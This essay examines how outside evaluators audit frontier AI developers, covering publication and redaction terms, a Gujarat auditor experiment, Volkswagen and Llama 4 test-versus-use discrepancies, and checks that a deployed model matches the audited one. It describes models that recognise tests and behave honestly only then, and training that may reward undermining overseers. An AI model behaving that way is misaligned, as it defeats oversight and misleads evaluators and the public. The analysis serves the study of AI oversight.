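In October Reuters published the first account of the private talks. Two people familiar with them said that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because the companies worried that findings could reveal trade secrets. The two people said both companies still wanted strict editorial control on 5 October. One person said that by 8 October the talks between Anthropic and some evaluators appeared to have moved on from that position. Reuters gives no reason for the shift and reports no similar one at OpenAI.

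Reuters also saw a contract with language that the laboratories already use in certain agreements, which can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information in its report without the company's consent. This is the firmest evidence in the story because it doesn't depend on the memory or motives of an unnamed source. Technology companies routinely put such clauses in contracts with all sorts of firms. An embedded evaluator is unusual, though, because nearly everything it learns on the company's premises is confidential. If it needs consent to publish each confidential fact, the company nearly has a veto over the report.

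Neither company's reply contradicts the story outright. Anthropic said the description did not accurately characterize *all* of its discussions, which leaves open that it accurately characterized some. It also said it had made clear to evaluators it had worked with before that they control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they publish. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the *full text* of reports. Its standard practice is to redact confidential information, and evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

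For new evaluators, Anthropic instead reserves the right to comment on reports and approve them while the evaluators learn how its models operate and the two sides establish a working relationship. Reuters doesn't specify which terms apply to Faculty. A probation period makes some sense, because a newcomer may misread an internal test or fail to recognize a trade secret. But Anthropic could correct most misreadings by commenting on a draft, and could protect its secrets with a power to redact. The right to approve a report goes further than either. It also gives a new evaluator a reason to be agreeable, since Anthropic presumably decides when the probation ends.

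### Leaks to rivals and evidence of danger

The two sides are guarding against different threats. The companies are seeking trillion-dollar valuations and fear leaks to competitors. The evaluators fear that the company or one of its models will hide something dangerous. Both fears are reasonable, and they concern many of the same files.

Apollo's work at OpenAI, which the two organizations agreed to in November, is a good example. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, Apollo will receive relevant code and datasets, intermediate snapshots of models to query, and records of reinforcement learning, in which a developer trains a model by rewarding some of its behaviour. Those records include the model's reasoning, where available, and the rewards it received. Apollo needs them to find out whether training has rewarded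 models for undermining their overseers. A competitor would want the same records, and a person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this kind of overlap can lead to arguments and redactions.

One safeguard under discussion in October was to have company employees observe the embedded teams as they work. An observer could stop someone from copying a file, answer questions on the spot, and protect an honest evaluator against a false accusation of leaking. But the company would then know which leads the evaluators are following, and a hostile company could prepare its explanations or tidy up the next set of records. Employees are also less likely to volunteer bad news while a colleague is taking notes. The risk would be smaller if the company logged which files evaluators opened and gave the log to someone outside management, who would consult it only after a suspected leak.

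Another proposal would bar evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. This would do little harm if it applied only to individuals, although small organizations would have to split their few specialists into separate teams. Applying it to whole organizations would be a serious problem, because an evaluator could no longer compare one laboratory's safeguards with another's, as METR did in May when it reported on four companies together. The evaluator would also depend on a single company for all its embedded access, so it would have more to lose from a dispute with that company. However, the rule would remove one conflict of interest, since an evaluator with two hosts might favour one over the other.

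### The contracts OpenAI signed

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organizations. Each is to examine alignment (whether models do what their developers intend) or the safeguards against models that don't.

| Assessor | What it examines | Limits on the work |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Covers only agreed claims, models and periods; OpenAI selects the employees it may interview |
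| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | One training run in the first phase; the scope of a second assessment is not yet agreed |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests are good enough | Six weeks and a handful of models; no published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

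These terms give assessors more than the August investigators had. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo is sending six people for four months and can query models at several stages of training. Transluce can read models' raw reasoning and a large number of transcripts. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

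This is still not the access Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack and that only two of the four seemed able to interview staff at all. If an employee whom OpenAI has not pre-approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

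The narrow scope probably matters more than Slack. The AI blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but notes that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assignment was narrower than METR had proposed. Thezvi thinks Goodfire's role looks like contract work. Goodfire had reportedly turned down an acquisition by OpenAI, which suggests some independence, but a team whose main job is to help OpenAI's researchers debug their training runs is not really auditing them.

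Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI sets different terms for each assessor and often approves the members of their teams. The magazine's parent organization is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the published terms confirm both points. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's statement that the assessments support its commitments under the White House accord. OpenAI has probably met those commitments, but Altman's pledge is stricter. Mikita Balesni, one of three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, recalls watching outside auditors bargain for small improvements in access that the pledge should have made unnecessary.

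Transluce's six weeks were to begin in early December, so its findings will probably not appear before mid-January 2027. Less is public about progress at Anthropic. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI шукає загрози у власному ШІ* says in one sentence that Anthropic has given METR researchers employee-level access, but gives no supporting detail.

### How an adverse finding would fare

Suppose an evaluator working on Transluce's terms discovers, in the fifth of its six weeks at OpenAI, that one of the company's tests for deception doesn't work. The raw reasoning of an internal-only model shows that it recognized the test and answered honestly only for that reason. A released model does the same, though less often. An OpenAI researcher mentions in passing that the team has known about the problem since spring. The company plans to release its next model in three weeks.

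The evaluator would first want more time and more models to confirm the finding. It can ask for them, but OpenAI decides, and a refusal would leave the finding preliminary. The evaluator may at least report publicly what it requested and what OpenAI declined.

OpenAI receives the report before publication, and under its September principles it should have time to fix what the evaluator found. Security researchers often give companies such a period so that criminals can't exploit a flaw before it is fixed. Here the fix might take months of work on the test, and the new model could reach the public in the meantime. Disputes also take time, since they go from OpenAI's contact person to its executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, though the evaluator can also go to the committee directly.

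OpenAI could not rewrite the report, because Transluce has editorial control. A new evaluator at Anthropic would be in a weaker position. If Anthropic has the right to approve the report, it can withhold approval until the wording is gentler, and an evaluator who has three weeks to warn the public may well agree. OpenAI has influenced wording even without such a right: the August investigators changed emphasis and tone in response to its comments.

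Most of the evidence could then be kept out of the published report. The agreement prevents Transluce from publishing any results about internal-only models, which would exclude the clearest example. OpenAI could ask for quotations from the released model's reasoning to be removed on the grounds that they are non-public information. The researcher's remark would also be hard to use, at least under the terms Apollo accepted. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report that it declined.

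The ban on releasing internal-only results worries me more as a general rule than as a way of hiding one embarrassing fact. Readers can draw conclusions when a company refuses to release a particular result, but they can't infer anything about the results from a ban that was agreed in advance and covers good and bad ones alike. The ban would also cover a model like the one behind most of the July attack, and the August investigators were under no such restriction.

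The committee would receive the unredacted findings. This protects against a manager who wants to hide bad news, provided the committee is willing to act on them. It doesn't help customers, regulators or other laboratories, who would read only the public version.

OpenAI could end the evaluator's access afterwards without breaking a contract, because the pilot ends after six weeks. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow it with a broader assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, but they have not finalized the details, and OpenAI could let the talks stall. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

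### Redaction for security and editorial control

A company redacts for security when it removes a detail because publishing it would do harm, however the detail reflects on the company. It exercises editorial control when it decides which conclusions the evaluator may publish or how strongly to state them. One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the company would have removed the same detail from a favourable report. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI comes close to applying this test, since OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information but may not request them simply because a finding is unfavourable.

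The companies have a good case for a firm right to redact. Trade secrets and instructions for misuse can't be taken back once they are public, whereas an evaluator can still publish a withheld finding later. Evaluators will sometimes misjudge what is sensitive, especially when they are new to a company's systems. A company that expects leaks will also show its evaluators less, so a firm right to redact may lead to better access.

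Company approval of the whole report is harder to defend. If a company can block reports it dislikes, readers have to discount the favourable ones that do appear, including those the evaluator would have written without the company's veto. An honest company therefore loses credibility by insisting on approval. Marc Warner, Faculty's chief executive, told Reuters that evaluators "are only useful if people can trust what they report". A company can correct factual errors without the power to block a report, by sending comments or publishing a reply.

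In practice, redaction can give OpenAI much of the power of editorial control. OpenAI can leave a conclusion untouched, remove the transcripts and numbers behind it, and then dispute the conclusion in public. Readers would have to decide which organization to trust. Apollo and Transluce both obtained the right to explain how redactions affected a report, which discourages this tactic but doesn't restore the evidence.

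An opinion piece in the Financial Express proposes that an independent reviewer with security expertise decide what to withhold from an evaluator's report where disclosure could enable harm. The public version would still include the evaluator's conclusion, the reasons for any redactions and any material disagreement. This seems better than letting the evaluator or the company decide, because the evaluator may underrate a security risk and the company has an interest in exaggerating one. The reviewer would have to see the unredacted report, which adds another possible source of leaks, and somebody other than the company would have to appoint and pay the reviewer.

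## An experiment in India on who pays the auditor

Somebody other than the company could also choose and pay the evaluator. Four economists and the environmental regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, tested this idea on pollution auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compares the old system, in which a factory hired and paid its own auditor, with a new one in which the factory did neither.

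### Audits for less than they cost

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat introduced yearly environmental audits for plants with high pollution potential. Each plant hired a private audit firm. The firm's staff visited once in each of three seasons, sampled the wastewater and the boiler chimney, and reported to both the plant and the regulator.

The court had anticipated conflicts of interest. An audit team needed qualified engineers and chemists and could audit at most 15 plants a year. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports, and it could close a plant that submitted no audit report and cut off its water and electricity.

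The prices suggest that these safeguards did little. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, and auditors and plants both said that some reports sold for as little as 10,000. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000, so auditors were probably skipping many measurements and making up the results. Plants could shop around for a lenient auditor, and a reputation for leniency brought auditors more work. The regulator distrusted the reports and gave most of them only a cursory review.

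### The four changes

The trial covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. By lottery, 233 of them came under new rules for the audit years 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 stayed under the old ones. The new rules differed in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, 45,000 rupees in the first year, which covered the cost of the work and left a small profit.
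- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same spots, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds, but the colleges came unannounced.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

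Late in the second year, the colleges also took repeat measurements at some of the plants under the old rules. The auditors there had no warning, and the results did not affect their pay. Duflo and colleagues could therefore compare auditors' reports with independent readings under both systems.

### What the repeat measurements showed

The falsification is easiest to see in the readings for suspended particulates, the fine particles that come out of a boiler chimney. Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit, while the colleges found that 59% were above it. The auditors reported readings just below the limit for most plants, which showed compliance without looking suspiciously good. They did this even for some plants that were much cleaner, presumably because it was cheaper to invent an ordinary number than to document a very low one.

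| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings just under the limit (75–100% of it), according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| The same, according to the colleges | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, as the last row shows, so a report of compliance became much better evidence of actual compliance. Under the old rules, auditors reported about 85% of all readings as compliant, and at least a third of those reports were false. Under the new rules, they reported about 67% as compliant, and at least about 8% of those reports were false.

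Auditors under the old rules also understated pollution, by an average of 0.30 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). For one common measure of organic waste in water, that would be about 60 milligrams per litre, twice the legal limit. The new rules reduced this understatement by nearly 70%.

About six months after the last audits, pollution at plants under the new rules was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants, and capping their extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

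The share of readings within the limit hardly rose, because the reductions came from the worst polluters. The regulator rarely threatened to close a plant or cut off its power for a reading slightly over the limit, but it took one of those steps in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit. The plants furthest over the limit therefore faced the greatest risk from accurate reports.

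### Which change made the difference

The trial did not measure how much each of the four changes contributed, because every plant under the new rules got all four. The sample was too small to test them separately.

Pay for accuracy began a year after the other changes, so there is some weaker evidence of its separate effect. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules fell during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations just as the bonuses started, with no similar jump at the other plants. Something else could have changed at the same time, but the timing suggests that the bonuses made auditors more truthful. There is also tentative evidence that the repeat measurements helped, because auditors under the old rules reported more accurately if the colleges had recently checked one of their plants. There is no comparable evidence for the separate effects of random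 assignment or the central pool.

The trial does count against two simpler explanations: that better auditors signed up for the new scheme, and that auditors did better work because they had more money. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new ones. Extra income should have improved auditors' work at both groups of plants, not just at those under the new rules.

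Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depended on one another. An auditor who gets a higher fee but faces no checks can keep the extra money or share it with the plant. If there are checks but the plant chooses its auditor, auditors can still win business by being lenient. Even if auditors are paid from a central pool, plants can shop around for a lenient one unless someone else assigns them. This is economic reasoning, not a result of the trial, but it is a good reason to doubt that any one change would achieve much alone.

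### The plants were still unwilling

Under the new rules, the plants had the same reasons as before to want a clean report, but their auditors no longer had much to gain by providing one. So oversight doesn't always fail when the company being examined is unwilling. In Gujarat it failed when unwilling companies could choose and pay their auditors, and it worked much better when they couldn't.

The reform mainly dealt with auditors who went along with a deception, but an audit can also fail because the company deceives an honest auditor. A Gujarat auditor who wanted the true reading could usually take it, but under both sets of rules plants knew the audit dates in advance, so they could switch on their filters or run the boiler at lower power that day. Duflo and colleagues expected more of this under the new rules, if anything. A plant that can no longer buy a false reading has more reason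 to stage a good one. An honest auditor who comes by appointment would miss this, though an unannounced repeat visit might catch it.

### How AI audits differ

Gujarat's audits were compulsory, and the regulator had real power over the plants. In the year before the trial, it had cut off the utilities of about 10% of them. Even so, about 30% of plants filed no report in a given year. Some had closed or disputed that the rules applied to them, but others risked the penalty, and the dirtiest plants under the old rules seem to have been especially likely not to file. An AI developer that disliked its assigned auditor could decline the audit unless a law required it.

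A bigger difference is that an outsider can measure pollution again. A technician needs access to the outlet pipe or the chimney, but not to the plant's records or explanations, and gets a number that anyone can compare with a legal limit. A second AI evaluator would have to get the same snapshot of the model, in the same configuration, from the developer. Many of the questions about a model also have no agreed unit of measurement. Two honest teams could study the same model for a month and disagree about whether it would work covertly against its developer. Without a reliable answer to check their reports against, nobody could pay them for accuracy.

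As a partial substitute, a second team could rerun a random sample of the first team's tests on a stored snapshot of the model. This would expose a lazy or lenient evaluator, but not a developer that had supplied the wrong snapshot. The second team could also keep its questions secret. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a test of Google's Gemini by AVERI, the organization where Brundage works. Encryption hid AVERI's questions from Google and the model's weights from AVERI.

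In another approach, from a theoretical proposal that Duflo and colleagues cite, the overseer secretly changes something and checks whether the auditor reports it. For AI, someone could train a model with a hidden fault, place it among the models an evaluator examines, and make the evaluator's pay depend on finding the fault. This would measure the evaluator's skill and candour, but only for faults that someone had thought to plant.

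Random assignment would be harder too. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms that could all do the same job. Only a few organizations evaluate the most advanced AI models, and they specialize. Apollo Research, for example, focuses on deception, and SecureBio on biological risks. A lottery across all of them would often pick the wrong expert, while a lottery within one specialty might have only two or three entrants. Evaluators also need time to learn a company's systems, so yearly reassignment would waste much of their work. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for financial auditors, who face the same problem.

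### Who pays for AI audits

Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors who compete for contracts from the companies they assess may rubber-stamp those companies' practices, and say this happened in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. They list other possible sources of money, including insurers, a pool run by a regulator, business customers in high-stakes sectors and an industry levy. They think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention, but recommend no model because there is so little evidence on how well the alternatives work.

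An insurer that underestimates a risk loses money, so it has good reason to want accurate audits. But its losses stop at the policy limit, which gives it less reason to care about a catastrophe that would cost far more. Business customers care mostly about the product they buy and might not pay to examine an internal model like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. A compulsory levy run by a body that also assigns the auditors would be closest to the Gujarat system.

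Today the non-profit evaluators rely heavily on donations, but they differ on what support they accept. METR accepts free computing from AI companies but no money from them or from employees of the leading ones. Barnes wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR was previously open to donations from such employees if they made up less than half of its funding and did not come from senior decision-makers. METR has grown even while refusing this money. In August it announced about $71 million in commitments over six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024, according to CNBC.

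Transluce received 32% of its 2025 revenue from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations, according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*. By early November it had not carried out any paid evaluations, though its policy allows them.

OpenAI compensates outside assessors with money or subsidized computing and says that payment never depends on the results, according to a summary by Stan Ventures. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the public letter from September, would require that embedded evaluators' payment not depend on their results. This is a sensible minimum, but an auditor on a fixed fee may still soften a report to be hired again.

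The problem can remain even when there is no fee, as METR's unpaid August investigation showed. Because the company controls future access, which donors can't supply, it has much the same power over METR that a plant had over the auditor it paid. The pooled funding that Anthropic favours in the long term would therefore solve only part of the problem if each company still chose its evaluators.

Some critics think that donations also compromise evaluators. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) traces much of the evaluators' funding to charities backed by billionaires who also invest in AI companies, and notes that staff move between the companies, the charities and the evaluators. He asks whether the public would trust a similar arrangement if the companies were BP and Shell. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), he objects that the AI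 Evaluator Forum's own standard lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies and does not cover evaluators with pending job offers from those companies. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that other critics have attacked evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much of AI safety research.

Bak-Coleman says his point is about the structure and how it looks to the public, and he does not show that a donor changed a finding. A donor also has less direct influence than a client who can refuse to let the evaluator back in, and some donors may prefer alarming findings to reassuring ones. But his objection is harder to dismiss for AI than it would have been in Gujarat, where a college technician could expose a false reading no matter who had paid for it. Most AI audits have no such check, so readers have to rely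 more on what they know about an evaluator's funding and ties.

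## Products that differ between the test and real use: Volkswagen and Llama 4

In Gujarat, plants knew when the auditor was coming and could run their boilers more gently that day. A manufacturer can go further and sell a product that performs well in the official test but much worse in ordinary use. Volkswagen did this in the United States with diesel cars from model years 2009 to 2015. Official testers missed it for years, even though they used working instruments on genuine Volkswagens.

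A carmaker needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for every model it sells in the US. To get one, it has to show that the car stays within the pollution limits while running on rollers in a laboratory, following a fixed schedule of speeds. Carmakers later retest some cars that customers have been driving, and the EPA picks and tests a few dozen more itself each year. None of these checks revealed a problem with Volkswagen's diesels.

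### Three cars on the road

The first sign of trouble came from a small research contract. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure how much diesel cars in the United States polluted in everyday driving. In later slides, the university's emissions centre, CAFEE (2019), put the award at about $69,387 and said that "serendipity played a major role".

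The engineers fitted portable instruments to three cars and measured their exhaust on five routes covering highways, city streets and hills. They also drove one car nearly 4,000 km, mostly on highways between California and Washington State. Two of the cars also ran on the rollers at the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's regulator. The table shows the cars' nitrogen oxide results from ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S.* Nitrogen oxides contribute to smog and respiratory illness, and the limit was about 0.043 grams per kilometre.

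| Car | On the road | In CARB's laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 15 to 35 times the limit | 0.022 g/km, about half the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | 5 to 20 times the limit | 0.016 g/km, a bit over a third of the limit |
| BMW X5 | Within the limit, except for about 10 times the limit on rural hills | Not tested |

Per kilometre, then, the Jetta emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much on the road as it did in the laboratory.

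The BMW made these results more convincing. It cleaned its exhaust with the same kind of system as the Passat, and it mostly stayed within the limit on the same routes. Faulty instruments or a general weakness of diesel engines were therefore unlikely to explain the Volkswagens' readings. But the BMW went far over the limit on hills, so a high reading on the road didn't prove cheating. The engineers had also tested only one car of each model, and any one car can have a fault. These limits left plenty of room for the innocent explanations that Volkswagen went on to give.

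### Volkswagen's explanations

The engineers published their results in May 2014. According to EPA's later notice of violation, Volkswagen then spent more than a year telling EPA and CARB that the high readings came from technical faults and unexpected driving conditions. In December 2014, the company recalled close to half a million cars for a repair. CARB began retesting repaired cars in May 2015 and found that the repair had done little.

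The regulators then refused to certify Volkswagen's 2016 diesels until it could explain the emissions, so the company stood to lose a year of sales. On 3 September 2015 it admitted that it had built the cars to behave differently during tests. The two agencies made this public on 18 September in CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. They credited the West Virginia researchers with raising the question and counted roughly 482,000 cars. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* describes another notice, which the agency issued in November, about larger diesels from Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche that emitted up to nine times the limit.

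In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies, including conspiracy to defraud the United States and obstruction of justice. It agreed to pay $2.8 billion in criminal penalties and $1.5 billion in civil penalties. A 2016 settlement with regulators and car owners was worth up to $14.7 billion, most of it for buying back or repairing cars.

The West Virginia engineers succeeded because anyone could buy or rent the cars and drive them on public roads, without Volkswagen's permission and on routes it didn't choose. But their instruments could only show that emissions were too high, not why. To find out why, the regulators had to use their power over certificates that Volkswagen wanted. A research group with the same readings but without that power might have spent years exchanging letters with the company about whether hills or faulty parts were to blame.

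A week after the announcement, EPA also told carmakers it would start screening for cars that behave differently in tests than on the road, using tests it would not describe in advance.

### Llama 4 on LMArena

Meta's Llama 4 is a much milder case, and no court or regulator has found fraud. It concerns LMArena, also known as Chatbot Arena, a website where people type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores, much like chess ratings, and publishes a ranking that developers like to advertise.

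On 5 April 2025 Meta publicly released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick. According to Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), "an experimental chat version" of Maverick had scored 1417 on LMArena. That put it second, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Meta had not released the experimental version. According to *Llama 4*, in the newsletter Interconnects, people who ran the public version soon noticed that it behaved very differently, even with Meta's recommended system prompt.

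LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the votes, along with the answers people had voted on. The experimental version wrote long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons, and it dropped from second to fifth when the site corrected for length and formatting. The released version came 32nd when LMArena tested it, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Meta had therefore advertised a rank that its released model did not reach. The 31 models above it weren't necessarily more useful, since the gaps between scores were often tiny and some widely used Anthropic models ranked below older systems.

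Meta's documentation described the ranked version as "optimized for conversationality". A spokesperson said the company experimented with "all types of custom variants" and that this one happened to do well on LMArena. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led generative AI at Meta, denied a separate rumour that the company had trained Llama 4 on test questions. He blamed the model's uneven quality on other companies' early set-ups for serving it. The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* notes that the entry did not explicitly break LMArena's rules.

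In a statement that the independent researcher Simon Willison (2025) reproduced, LMArena said that Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made the customization clearer. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, was harsher. He said in an interview reported in January 2026 that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* shows that he was leaving on bad terms, but he was also in a position to know.

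Volkswagen misled its regulators for more than a year, broke the law and pleaded guilty. Meta disclosed that the ranked version of Llama 4 was experimental, and did so in the same sentence that gave the score. Many readers missed the disclosure, and the dispute is about whether it was enough.

The cases also differ in whether auditors could have caught them by checking that the tested product was the one released. Meta entered one model on LMArena and released another, so comparing the two files would have immediately shown the mismatch. Volkswagen's regulators tested the same cars that customers drove, so even a perfect check would have found nothing wrong.

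### Choosing the best of 27 variants

Three weeks after the release, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had tested 27 private variants on LMArena over three months in the run-up to Llama 4, or 43 including those on the site's ranking for image tasks. Google had tested ten in the same period. Companies did not have to publish the scores of variants they dropped, and nothing guaranteed that a ranked model was the same as the one customers could use.

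Singh and colleagues argue that a company can raise its score this way without building a better model. Suppose it enters *N* variants and publishes only the highest score. Each score is partly luck, because it depends on which people happened to vote on which prompts. If variant *k* gets an estimated score β̂ₖ, then

E[max(β̂₁, …, β̂_N)] > E[β̂ₖ]

whenever *N* is at least 2, the variants are equally good on average and the scores vary at all. The winner is therefore likely to be a variant that was lucky as well as good.

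Singh and colleagues disagree with LMArena about how large the effect is. Their paper puts the simulated gain at about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 variants in another, and these figures are hard to reconcile. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objects that such numbers depend on how much spread the researchers chose to give their simulated variants. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 variants with 3,000 votes, which shrinks to nothing as new votes come in.

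Singh and colleagues also tried it on the real site by entering two identical copies of a small model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena correctly answers that the margins of error overlap, but it also publishes ranks, and companies advertise those. If the margins of roughly 20 points are the usual 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical models would on average score about 20 points too high, which is enough to gain several places but far less than 100 points. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them, and even their margins overlap slightly.

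Several of these researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. LMArena says that every developer may test variants privately, that its policy has been public since March 2024, and that it helped Cohere test nine unreleased models. The researchers also didn't see the final scores of Meta's private variants, so they can't say how much Meta gained.

LMArena considers it good to help a company find its best model, and it publishes scores only for models that the company releases. Willison objects that this misses the main point, because a company can still test dozens of models and keep every score but the highest private. Both can be right. If the variants really differ, the winner will keep its lead as new votes come in after release. But a company that picks a model because voters on one website like it may be giving up something that those voters don't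 notice.

The same thing could happen in a safety evaluation without any deception. A developer might run a test for dangerous behaviour on 27 snapshots of a model and release the one with the fewest failures. This is a sensible way to choose, but its score will probably make it look safer than it is. An auditor should ask how many snapshots the developer tested, and test the released one on new questions.

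LMArena, which now calls itself Arena, has since tightened its rules. Under its April 2026 policy, a developer that enters an unreleased model must confirm in writing that it is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. It also removes any model that the public still can't use two weeks after the score appears. The written confirmation alone would do little to stop a dishonest developer, but Arena can later check it against the public model.

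### Matching the audited model to the deployed one

An auditor of a commercial AI model faces a harder version of Arena's problem. Maverick's weights were public, so outsiders could run the released version. Most leading models are available only through the developer's servers, and users can't see which version they are using. The developer can also change the weights, the system prompt or the filters the day after the audit.

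| What could differ from the audited version | How an auditor could check | What the check could miss |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Compare digital fingerprints of the audited file and the file in use | A false fingerprint from the developer's servers |
| The system prompt, filters and tools | Put the same questions to both versions and compare the answers | Differences on questions the auditor didn't ask |
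| The version that particular users get | Repeat the comparison from many ordinary accounts | A variant for a few customers |
| The version in use next month | Repeat it at random times and after every update | A change that the developer reverses between checks |

The fingerprint in the first row is a cryptographic hash, a short string that a computer calculates from a file and that changes if even one weight does. An auditor can easily hash a file they have, but it is hard to show that the developer is using the same file to serve customers, because the developer runs the servers. Proof from the hardware could in principle help. Hashes also raise false alarms, since developers often compress a model's weights to serve it more cheaply, which changes the hash but may barely change the behaviour.

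The alternative is to compare what the two versions write. One answer from each is not enough, because a model usually picks its words partly at random and may answer the same question differently each time. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin therefore collected several answers to each prompt from both sources and tested whether the two sets could have come from the same model. With an average of ten answers per prompt, their test typically detected an altered model about 77% of the time. They then tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's earlier Llama models, and 11 gave answers that did not match those from the weights Meta had published. Most of these providers were probably saving money or had made a mistake in the set-up, and few customers would have known.

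This method needs a trustworthy copy of the model to compare against. Gao and colleagues had one because Meta publishes its weights. For a closed model, the auditor would have to keep the audited version somewhere the developer can't alter it, such as on a sealed machine. Otherwise, the developer would control both versions being compared. Developers will worry that the auditor's copy could be stolen.

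A provider that expects the test can also try to beat it. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai et al., 2025) examined providers that swap in a cheaper model for only some requests, or that recognize test questions and answer them with the advertised model. Tests that use only the text of the answers did poorly against these tactics. Word probabilities gave stronger evidence, but many companies do not reveal them. *DiFR* (Karvonen et al., 2025) describes a method in which the provider and the checker agree in advance on the random numbers the model will use to pick its words. The checker can then rerun a request on a trusted copy of the model and expect nearly the same text. This could detect a heavily compressed version within a few hundred words, but it requires a trusted copy and a provider that will use the agreed numbers.

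An auditor can make evasion harder by looking like a customer. Suppose a developer serves a different model to 5% of its users, chosen at random. An auditor with one account would have a 5% chance of getting that model. With 20 unrelated accounts the chance would be about 64%, and with 60 it would be about 95%. This works only if the developer can't link the accounts to the auditor, for example through a shared credit card. Extra accounts also don't help if the developer serves the other model only to one government department or large customer.

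Such checks also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a model, its software or its users' behaviour can make an audit's conclusion misleading within days or weeks. They propose that auditors state the conditions under which a finding holds, and that the finding lapse automatically once those conditions fail. They would combine periodic deep audits with automatic monitoring of the public product. A developer that quietly changed its system prompt would then lose its certificate until someone reviewed the product again. This seems right, though minor updates could trigger many reviews.

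None of this would deal with a product like Volkswagen's. A model with the audited weights and system prompt may still behave better when its input looks like a test. To find out, an auditor has to watch the model in ordinary use or write tests that the model can't distinguish from ordinary use. This is laborious but possible for a public chatbot, because an auditor can open an account and ask for the same kinds of help as other customers.

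### Models that outsiders cannot use

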